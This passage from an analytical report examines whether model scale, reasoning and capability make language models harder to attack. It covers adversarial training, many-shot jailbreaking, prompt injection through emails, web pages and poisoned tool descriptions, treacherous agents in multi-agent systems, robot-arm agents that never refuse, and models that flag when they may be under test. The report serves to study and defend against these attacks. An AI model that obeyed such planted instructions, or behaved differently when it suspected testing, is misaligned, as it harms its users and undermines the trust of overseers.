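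Training on a few thousand well-chosen examples largely fixed a problem that making the model 50 times larger had not solved on the spam task. This makes it harder to argue that the models lacked understanding. They had what they needed to classify the attacked emails correctly, and a brief correction was enough to make them do it. If the correction supplied the missing understanding, as a defender of scale might say, then developers can add understanding in an afternoon without waiting for larger models.

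Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, and therefore fewer adversarial examples. They still used more compute, because the compute needed to find and train on each example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest Pythia model needs about 1,500 times as much compute per example as the smallest, so if it needed only a tenth as many examples, its adversarial training would still use 150 times as much. A developer who has to pay people to invent new jailbreaks might care most about needing fewer of them, while one who can generate attacks automatically might care more about compute.

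Models of all sizes improved at similar rates from wherever they started. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. A head start, rather than faster learning, may therefore partly explain why larger models needed fewer examples.

Attack success rates after adversarial training also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a search engine, by searching for edits that would push an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. With a moderate search, adversarial training seemed to cut the success rate from 72% to 9%. When the search ran four times as long and considered more candidates at each step, it succeeded against the trained model 78% of the time, so the training had made attacks more laborious but prevented relatively few of them. Howe and colleagues found that their classifiers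 stayed robust against an attack with twice as many steps as the strongest one used in training, so their results don't seem to be due to weak test attacks.

### Learning more than the attack

Developers can't train a model on every attack it will meet, so scale could help most by making models better at generalizing from a few attacks. If larger models understand more, they should be better at this. In these experiments, the models only had to learn to ignore irrelevant strings of tokens.

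Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a different and weaker method of choosing the tokens. Larger models did not benefit more than smaller ones.

They then kept GCG but moved the string. During training it had always stood at the end of the text. When they put it nine tenths of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. This is the best evidence in the experiment that scale helps a model to generalise from the attacks it has seen. When they put the string at the beginning, no model of any size resisted it reliably. (The prefix test was expensive, so they ran it only once per model.)

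A person would find these three attacks nearly identical. Someone who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would also ignore it at the start. The larger models had learned something broader than "ignore the last ten tokens", but much narrower than "ignore gibberish". Howe and colleagues suggest that generalisation may itself improve with scale, with unfamiliar attacks requiring ever larger models. That would support the deficit view in the long run, but so far it is an extrapolation from one success and one failure.

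Training on a *weak* attack gave the reverse result. After small models were trained to resist random strings, GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models had basic weaknesses that training on any strange string could fix, whereas larger models already handled the basic cases and needed harder examples to improve. If so, developers of larger models will have to look for stronger attacks to train on.

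Protection transfers less well between different kinds of attack. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model of 3 billion parameters to resist token swaps, which cut their success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. Inserting an unrelated sentence still worked almost as often, 2.04% of the time compared with 2.33% before. Training against inserted sentences reduced their success rate to 0.03%. In a reranker, which puts search results in order, the same kind of training cut the success of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success of token swaps rose slightly, from 97.9% to 100%. Combining several kinds of adversarial training usually gave the broadest protection, though no combination stopped every attack. The combined training didn't make the rerankers or retrievers worse at their ordinary work.

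### Size and ordinary safety training

In one test, Howe and colleagues used models much closer to the chatbots people talk to. They used GCG to attack versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that its developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate fell steadily as the models grew, even though the researchers counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack.

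They suggest this is because the models had undergone safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it. This fits their results from training the classifiers on attacks. It remains a guess, because they didn't train the chatbots themselves and couldn't compare them with otherwise identical ones without safety training. Qwen2.5's developers have also published few details of how they trained each size, so the larger models may have had better safety training as well as more parameters.

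The result supports the cautious version of the argument, in which scale works together with the safety training developers already provide. It does not support the strongest version, in which scale alone is enough, and the spam and word-length tasks are direct evidence against that version. Its defenders can correctly reply that 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, but they still need a reason to expect the trend on spam to reverse in larger models. The good result on film reviews isn't such a reason unless they can explain why reviews are a better guide than spam.

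If larger models become robust mainly because they make better use of training, then the attacks they resist depend on what developers train them on. A company could train its largest model on thousands of examples of adversarial strings at the end of a message, see the attack success rate fall almost to zero, and release a model that still fails when someone moves the string to the front.

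## Abilities that help a model resist attack and abilities that expose it

Size is only a rough measure of capability, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how well they reason, how fast they pick up a pattern from examples and how faithfully they follow instructions. When researchers study these abilities separately, they find that some protect a model and others give an attacker something to exploit. On the deficit view, by contrast, all of them are parts of a general understanding that should protect the model.

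### Reasoning before answering

The best evidence for the deficit view comes from reasoning models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and varied how much computing power the models used before answering. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and gave the models no information about the kind of attack.

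Most of the tasks were deliberately artificial. The model was told to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled that passage and used it to try to make the model answer 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer. In a more realistic task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED".

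For any fixed effort by the attacker, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. If the attacker used a longer prompt or more attempts, the model needed more reasoning to resist. The outcome depended on both the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning, as the relative view would predict, but the defender could improve its odds just by letting the model reason longer. That is a much better result than Howe and colleagues got from larger models on spam.

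The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level then worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% of the time at the top three. Doubling the number of attempts needed is a real gain, but one determined person could still make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

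Even a little reasoning can help a model resist attack. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which choose actions without writing out any reasoning so that software can click through web pages quickly. They planted false comments on pages where the model had to do a simple calculation and press the right button. They also tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI chat model that can run with or without reasoning, on 48 of these tasks. With reasoning off, it pressed the attacker's button on 35.42% of the attacked pages. At low effort, where it wrote about 30 tokens of reasoning, the figure fell to 16.67%. When the prompt also told it to weigh outside claims against the page's own records, the attack success rate fell from 19.79% to 4.17%. The last figure represents only four of 96 pages, so it is imprecise, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

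### Clear rules and vague ones

Longer reasoning did not help against every attack. Zaremba and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests, up to 25 times each, until the target gave a useful answer. The rewriting model succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules. In one example, a request for help with plagiarism was reworded as a question about how people had plagiarised in the past. The target model described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation. An automatic grader marked this as help with wrongdoing, but they found nothing illegal in it. If a policy does not specify where general information ends and assistance begins, the model cannot find the line by thinking longer. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't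 fix its loopholes.

This explanation is convenient for a company testing its own products, and an attacker can get useful information from an innocent-looking question even if the model breaks no rule. But another OpenAI experiment supports it. The researchers combined 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks. The models' answers became safer almost steadily as reasoning increased, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of the answers to each request.

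Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens. When they raised that number from 100 to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and the share of attempts in which it kept a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every setting.

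Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as a reason, but it can't be the only one. One of their examples of a harmful request asks how to rob a bank, and a model doesn't need 16,000 tokens to recognize that as harmful. Whether it refuses probably depends on which requests its safety training taught it to refuse, and extra reasoning mostly doesn't change that.

Reasoning should then help most when the danger is hard to spot, and one experiment fits this well. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful aims that the attacker had split up and scattered through a long text.

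One of the models, GPT-oss-20b, responded safely to 7% of such inputs at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. The share of cases where it failed to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%, so better recognition of harm seems to explain most of the gain.

What the model reasons about also matters. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused than when a jailbreak worked, and that this share fell as the attacks became more complex. Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for far longer than usual at a given setting. Those may have been the harder cases, but a model can reason for a long time without considering the attack.

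### Where reasoning helps less, or helps the attacker

Reasoning helped much less against altered pictures. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that in OpenAI's experiments, a version of o1 that could process images misclassified 46% of these pictures with little reasoning and 39% with the most. The paper's explanation is that a model has to represent a picture properly before it can reason about it, so reasoning should mainly help models that are already somewhat robust.

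To test this, the researchers gave a reasoning model that could read pictures more time to think, but this added little robustness. After they gave the part that processes pictures some adversarial training, the same extra thinking helped significantly. In another test, they told three models to ignore any text inside a picture, then altered the picture to try to make them repeat it. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack, made almost no difference to the middle one and failed to protect the weakest. These results count against the deficit view, because extra reasoning helped much only after adversarial training had supplied some robustness.

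Reasoning can also leak. Suppose each token of a model's reasoning has the same small chance p of revealing a secret. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found this pattern when they assumed that attackers could read the reasoning. When they attacked one model with planted instructions, the share of runs in which its reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. They note that this matters less when the attacker only wants to change the final answer, but a secret leaks as soon as it appears where the attacker can read it.

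Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but that doesn't help if the model can act while reasoning. When Wu and colleagues let models call software tools as they reasoned, the share of one model's runs with at least one unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13% as its reasoning limit grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The tools were simulated, and the model had not been built to use them, so commercial systems may behave differently.

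In a few tests, longer reasoning made the final answer worse too. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that interpret physical scenes, ran Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases. Turning reasoning on raised the success rate of prompt injection from 54.6% to about 67%, while attacks that altered the picture worked about as often as before. The medium and high reasoning settings produced nearly the same amount of text, so the test effectively compares reasoning with no reasoning. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) also reports that models became easier to attack as they reasoned longer, although they still refused more than 99% of harmful requests when not under attack.

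These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. In the tests where reasoning helped against planted instructions, the prompt usually contained a rule against following them, and Wu and colleagues credit much of the gain to that rule. Without such a rule, thinking longer about a planted instruction might only help a model work out how to obey it. The models and attacks also differed between the studies, so this explanation is a guess. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine leading reasoning models. Most were better than ordinary chat models at withstanding repeated pressure to change an answer, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

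### Learning from examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) describes an attack that exploits this ability. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end.

They measured how unlikely a harmful answer was, using the negative logarithm of its probability, and found that it followed a power law. With n examples in the prompt,

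unlikelihood ≈ C × n^(−α),

where C and α depend on the model and the task. If α were 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples would halve the unlikelihood. Larger models tended to have a larger α, so they picked up the harmful pattern from fewer examples. Ordinary safety training raised C but did little to α, which meant that an attacker could make up for the training with a longer prompt.

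The ability to learn quickly from examples is probably the clearest case of an ability that exposes a model. It is a large part of what makes language models useful, and it is the only ability the attack requires.

Reasoning models later proved harder to attack this way. When Zaremba and colleagues tried the attack on o1-preview and o1-mini, it succeeded on fewer than 5% of harmful requests. The success rate rose to as much as 25% when the requests were in the past tense, though some of those answers were harmless, like the one about plagiarism. On the maths problems, longer lists of examples made the attack more effective, and longer reasoning counteracted it. In one run, the model's reasoning included the observation that all the examples gave 42 as the answer and the option of doing the same. The model then returned to the instruction to ignore that passage and began the actual multiplication.

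The same model therefore learned the attacker's pattern quickly and could reject it if given time to reason. An attacker can try to cut that reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues tested prompts designed to do this, combined with 64 examples. These worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview, the stronger model. Developers can at least watch for answers produced with unusually little reasoning.

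### Following instructions too well

An AI agent, a model that can take actions with software, learns what each of its tools does from a written description. An attacker who controls the description can add an instruction, and a model that follows documentation carefully may carry it out. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 32 poisoned descriptions, five times each. They counted an attack as successful only if it left evidence on the test computer, such as a new file or a network request.

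GPT-4o carried out the planted instruction 99.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 72.3% of the time. All eight models also completed more than 90% of users' tasks, so a user would often have seen nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues say that the better a model follows instructions, the more easily a poisoned manual misleads it, which they call a "Paradox of Capability". They say weaker models sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow the attacker's steps.

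The mechanism is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for the paradox. Liu and colleagues did not measure capability separately, and GPT-4o, which did worst, was the oldest of the eight models. Claude 4 Sonnet came out a year later and carried out 89.7% of the attacks. It is fairer to compare DeepSeek V3, which carried out 84.8%, with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on it, which carried out 90.0%. That difference is in the direction they expected, but it is small.

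Claude models occasionally refused to use a tool because its description contained an instruction unrelated to the task, such as collecting a security key. Claude and DeepSeek models sometimes carried out the attack, detected that the result conflicted with what the user wanted, and tried to undo the damage. That ability is useful, but it cannot reverse the leak of a password.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) built five systems in which several agents work together on tasks such as travel bookings, and secretly made one agent try to get the others to do something harmful. The agent succeeded 67.6% of the time with Llama 8B and 81.7% with Llama 70B. They also report that models with higher-quality output were more vulnerable.

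In these tests, however, the treacherous agent ran on the same model as its victims, so a larger model meant a better attacker as well as a different target. Nöther and colleagues also ran a simpler attack, in which the same fixed text told the agents to ignore their instructions. It succeeded 52.0% of the time with the 8B model and 64.1% with the 70B model. This gap is nearly as large as the one in the treacherous-agent tests, so the stronger attacker can't account for most of the difference in those tests. Qwen3, a reasoning model, was an exception to the trend. The treacherous agent had its lowest overall success rate against Qwen3, 40.1%, though it succeeded in 94.6% of the travel-planning tests.

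### Being misled and being able to finish

Most of these studies count an attack as successful only when the harm actually happens. A weak model can therefore look robust because it is incompetent. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction in a hundred emails and gives them to two models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to follow the instruction | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
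| Succeeds when it tries | 40% | 90% |
| Completes the harm | 32 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

A benchmark that counts completed harm would show attack success rising from 32% to 54%, even though the stronger model was harder to mislead. If both models had attempted the harm 80 times, the stronger one would have completed it 72 times, and the benchmark would have shown a larger rise with no change in susceptibility.

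The simplest remedy is to count attempts. Another is to have a legitimate user ask each model for the same steps. If the weaker model manages them 40% of the time, dividing 32% by 0.40 recovers the 80% that it tried. (This assumes that a model is equally competent when misled and when asked openly.)

The same confusion appeared in OpenAI's maths experiments. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed with very little reasoning, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and failed again with a lot. Zaremba and colleagues think the model could not follow the attacker's pattern properly at the lowest levels. Someone who tested only the lower levels would have concluded that reasoning makes models more vulnerable.

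The smaller model's weaker ability to finish the harmful action could also explain the result with the fixed text. If both Llama models were misled equally often, the smaller one would only have to finish the action about a fifth less often to produce the whole gap between 52.0% and 64.1%, which seems quite possible. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3 32B. It carried out only 15% of the attacks in which poisoned descriptions called for running commands, against 98% for GPT-4o, yet in the same tests it completed 99% of the users' tasks and carried out 96% of the attacks that involved injecting code. Liu and colleagues would need to show that it tried to run the commands and failed.

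In one experiment by Li and colleagues, four decision models showed both effects. On average, they chose the right button on 91.0% of unaltered pages. Some planted comments gave a false answer, and these worked better on harder problems, where the models couldn't easily check the answer, as the deficit view predicts. Other comments gave a false meaning for the numbers, for instance that a 2 on the page stood for −2. These worked better on easy problems, because a model that accepted the false meaning still had to do the sum correctly to reach the attacker's button. Telling the models to weigh the comments carefully made the comments about meaning more successful on three of the four.

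*Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) found a similar pattern for attacks that plant a false decision rule. These attacks succeeded more often in settings where the model was more accurate without an attack (a correlation of 0.62). The paper offers a different explanation, that models solve easy tasks with shortcuts, which a planted rule can easily replace. If so, the models looked capable but understood little, and the result is compatible with the deficit view. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

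Weaker models' inability to finish the attacker's task cannot explain every rise in attack success. In *RedPhys*, the model only had to choose an answer, which takes little skill, so the higher attack success rate with reasoning turned on suggests that the model became easier to mislead. The effect of size on many-shot jailbreaking also seems to reflect greater susceptibility, because it concerns how readily a model picks up the attacker's pattern.

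### A robot arm

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as it controlled a simulated robot arm by writing code. The tests ended in harm more often when the model reasoned more. Its overall attack success rate was 72.22% on the low reasoning setting, 75.00% on medium and 94.29% on high. This appears to be the reverse of what OpenAI found with o1, but the result is easy to misread without distinguishing abilities that help a model resist attack from abilities that expose it.

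The benchmark combines three quite different situations. In some tasks an attacker had planted instructions in an email or a software update. In others the user openly asked for something harmful, such as drawing a prohibited image. In the rest there was no attacker, only a user who hadn't noticed a danger, such as one who asks the robot to wipe a power strip when the cloth is visibly wet. The percentages correspond to these counts:

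| Task | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Openly harmful request | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Danger the user had not noticed | 12 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| All | 26 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 33 of 35 |

Only the planted instructions involved deceiving the model, and the attack success rate for those did not rise. The whole increase came from openly harmful requests and from dangers in the scene. Nearly half the tasks do not involve adversarial inputs in the usual sense, though the paper includes them in its attack success rate.

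Astra also never refused or asked for confirmation, at any level of effort. Sun and Zhang label all its other runs failed attempts, in which the agent tried to do the task but did not reach the unsafe outcome. At low effort it tried all 36 tasks and failed at ten, while at high effort it tried all 35 and failed at two. In the terms of the email example, susceptibility stayed at its maximum, but harm grew because reasoning made the agent better at finishing. The numbers are small, and the rise for openly harmful requests is based on a handful of runs.

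Extra reasoning might have helped the agent notice the wet cloth, but it evidently went into moving the arm instead. None of this is reassuring, because the robot's damage to the equipment is the same whether the agent was more gullible or just more skilful.

The important question for the deficit view is why the agent never refused, which *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) partly answers using a different set of robot tasks. The models it tested refused 73% to 84% of harmful requests when they answered in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a robot. Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because models given the same list of objects refused a dangerous request involving a brick in 68 of 70 samples when answering in text, but never refused it under one form of robot control. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the physical-robot requests when they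 answered in text, but went ahead without refusing in all 201 of their trials on the robot. They could evidently tell that most of these requests were harmful, so a better understanding of harm would not have been enough to stop them.

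## How capability and attack success line up in frontier models

Every commercial model has some abilities that help it resist attack and others that make it more vulnerable. Experiments on one ability at a time can't show their net effect. Measuring that requires attacking the models that companies release. Two large public competitions have done this, and both compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions often used to measure capability.

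### Two competitions

The security company Gray Swan ran both competitions with support from government institutes and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, which lasted a month in spring 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in simulated jobs. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant that knew its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. Participants could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. AI judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government institutes settled appeals.

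*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the successor competition, which allowed only attacks that used planted instructions. The attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent contract email as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack. The organisers hid the models' names from participants. They also asked developers to switch off external filters, so the results reflect the models rather than the software around them.

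| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attack success rate | Successes ÷ user sessions | Successes ÷ attempts |

The last row matters when comparing the two competitions' totals, which can't show whether models improved in between. Planted instructions had an average success rate of 27.1% in the first competition, while successes in the second came to 3.2% of attempts. But the first competition measured success by session, and a session could include many attempts. Dividing all its successes by attempts would have given an overall rate of about 3.4% instead of the 12.7% it reported. The second competition also made success harder by requiring concealment.

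Models are easier to compare within each competition. Zou and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but the exceptions were so large that they saw little consistent link between capability and robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored much better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly more robust. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

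In the second competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. The correlation between attack success rate and GPQA Diamond score was −0.31 (p = 0.3).

### What thirteen models can show

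A correlation of −1 would mean that attack success fell in a perfect straight line as science scores rose, and a correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

(−0.31)² ≈ 0.096.

Capability, as measured by GPQA Diamond, therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variance in attack success between models. The p-value means that if the two were unrelated, samples of this size would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

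Thirteen models are too few to rule out an effect of capability. The 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. At the low end, capability would account for more than half of the variance in attack success, and at the high end, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. If the true correlation were −0.31, a study would need about 80 models to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Both calculations are optimistic because they treat the models as independent, when several of the thirteen came from the same developers.

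The result is evidence against a very tight link between capability and robustness. If capability almost completely determined robustness, a sample of thirteen would probably have shown a much stronger correlation.

Dziemian and colleagues also tested attacks that had broken one model on the others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Models therefore seem to differ in general robustness, rather than each having its own unrelated flaws. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences more to a model's family and training method than to its capability.

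### Tasks with something wrong in them

A different kind of test offers more support for the view that capability helps. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, and made twelve faulty versions of each task. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon's tasks involve several pieces of software. A fault might be a missing figure, an irrelevant passage, or a false description of a tool. Ten models attempted the original tasks and the 300 faulty versions on each benchmark.

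Xu and colleagues measured each model's robustness by the share of its original score that it lost. The three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much as the others on average. On APEX-Agents, those three lost an average of about 8%, and the other seven lost about 27%. On Toolathlon, the averages were about 17% and 35%.

Yet two models of nearly equal capability could differ more than tenfold in the share of their score they lost. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 53 and 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. On Toolathlon, Pro lost 24.7% and Flash lost 23.6%, so Flash's greater fragility on APEX-Agents did not carry over.

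The measure can also make a model look robust when its original score was low. Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, at 2.5%, but it started at 40 and fell to 39. Flash fell from 88 to 47 and still scored higher than Kimi-K3. The samples are also small. GLM-5.2's original score of 16% on Toolathlon represents four tasks out of 25, so one lucky task would change its baseline by four percentage points. The relation between capability and robustness was not statistically significant on either benchmark.

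A language model wrote these faults to resemble things that go wrong in ordinary work, and another checked that each task still had a solution. Nobody searched for the fault most likely to make a particular model fail, so the faults are not adversarial inputs as this report uses the term, and *AgentPerturb* can't show how any of the ten models would do against an attacker. Performance on ordinary faults and on adversarial inputs can differ widely. More training data helped image classifiers much more with unfamiliar pictures than with adversarial ones.

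The tests reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. Xu and colleagues read 30 records in which Flash failed a faulty version of a task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, Flash never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it didn't raise the possibility in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools.

### The record of improvement

The strongest evidence that models are becoming harder to attack comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about their tests of new models. Zou and colleagues turned the attacks from the 2025 competition into a benchmark. Models of that time broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most approached 100% with ten. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model was tested on 19 of the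 44 scenarios. It failed 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and its failure rate was still close to zero with 100. TechFeed reports that Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it.

The replacement covers 28 scenarios and draws on 1,130 attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results from the system card for Opus 5:

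| Model | Developer | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Later models seem to have kept this improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

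These attacks come from a fixed collection found before Opus 5 existed, and attacks that break weak models often fail on strong ones. A low rate therefore shows that Opus 5 resists the best known attacks, but new ones designed specifically for it might succeed more often. There is less evidence about attacks tailored to a particular model. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives results for attacks that adapt to the coding agent they target. With 200 attempts per scenario, the success rate was 0.41% for Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

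The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long experts take to break a model's safeguards, rather than how often attacks succeed. In December 2025 it reported on tests of two models released six months apart. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one method that works across a range of harmful requests. They found one in about ten minutes for the earlier model and needed more than seven hours for the later one. That roughly fortyfold increase is hard to dismiss as a quirk of scoring, but the later model still took an expert only one long working day to break.

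There is less evidence on other developers' models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which covers only known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services). For Google, the best evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who ran their collection of 2,679 successful attacks on two generations of Gemini. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison favours the newer model.

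### How many attempts

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The same model could therefore look nearly safe or easy to break, depending on which figure a reader sees.

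If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The actual rate at 100 attempts is far lower, presumably because attacks always failed in some scenarios and quickly succeeded in others. An attacker who can choose the target would do better than average by looking for a scenario where attacks succeed quickly.

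The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat describes a test of Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Both results came from the same model, so a single capability score could not have predicted both.

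The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. No attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments either, with its safeguards on and its reasoning off, so the result is little help in judging how much the newer model improved.

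Newer models may also resist some test attacks because they detect that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, flagged that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. A real attacker would try to make a malicious web page look ordinary, and a model that relies on spotting artificial scenarios might be less cautious with it.

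### What else changed

This improvement doesn't by itself show that capability made the models robust. A model from late 2026 is more capable than one from early 2025, but its developer has also trained it more against attacks and often added better filters. All three rise with the release date. If attack success falls over the same period, a graph of it against capability will slope downwards even if capability contributed nothing.

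The competitions probably contributed to the security training. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, along with attacks on open models, to help it improve its defences. If a developer trains its next model on those attacks, part of the later improvement on a similar benchmark comes from adversarial training. Such training doesn't guarantee robustness, though. Meta had trained SecAlign-70B to resist prompt injection, but in the competition it belonged to a group of open models that were generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

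The effect of filters is easier to see, because a developer can switch them off without changing the model's capability. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Filters helped less in the test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer, where they reduced the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model with two levels of protection, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations. When Fable's classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests) block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards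 are just as robust. If that is right, the classifiers became better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A supporter of the deficit view could count this as capability producing security, although people had to build the classifiers for this purpose.

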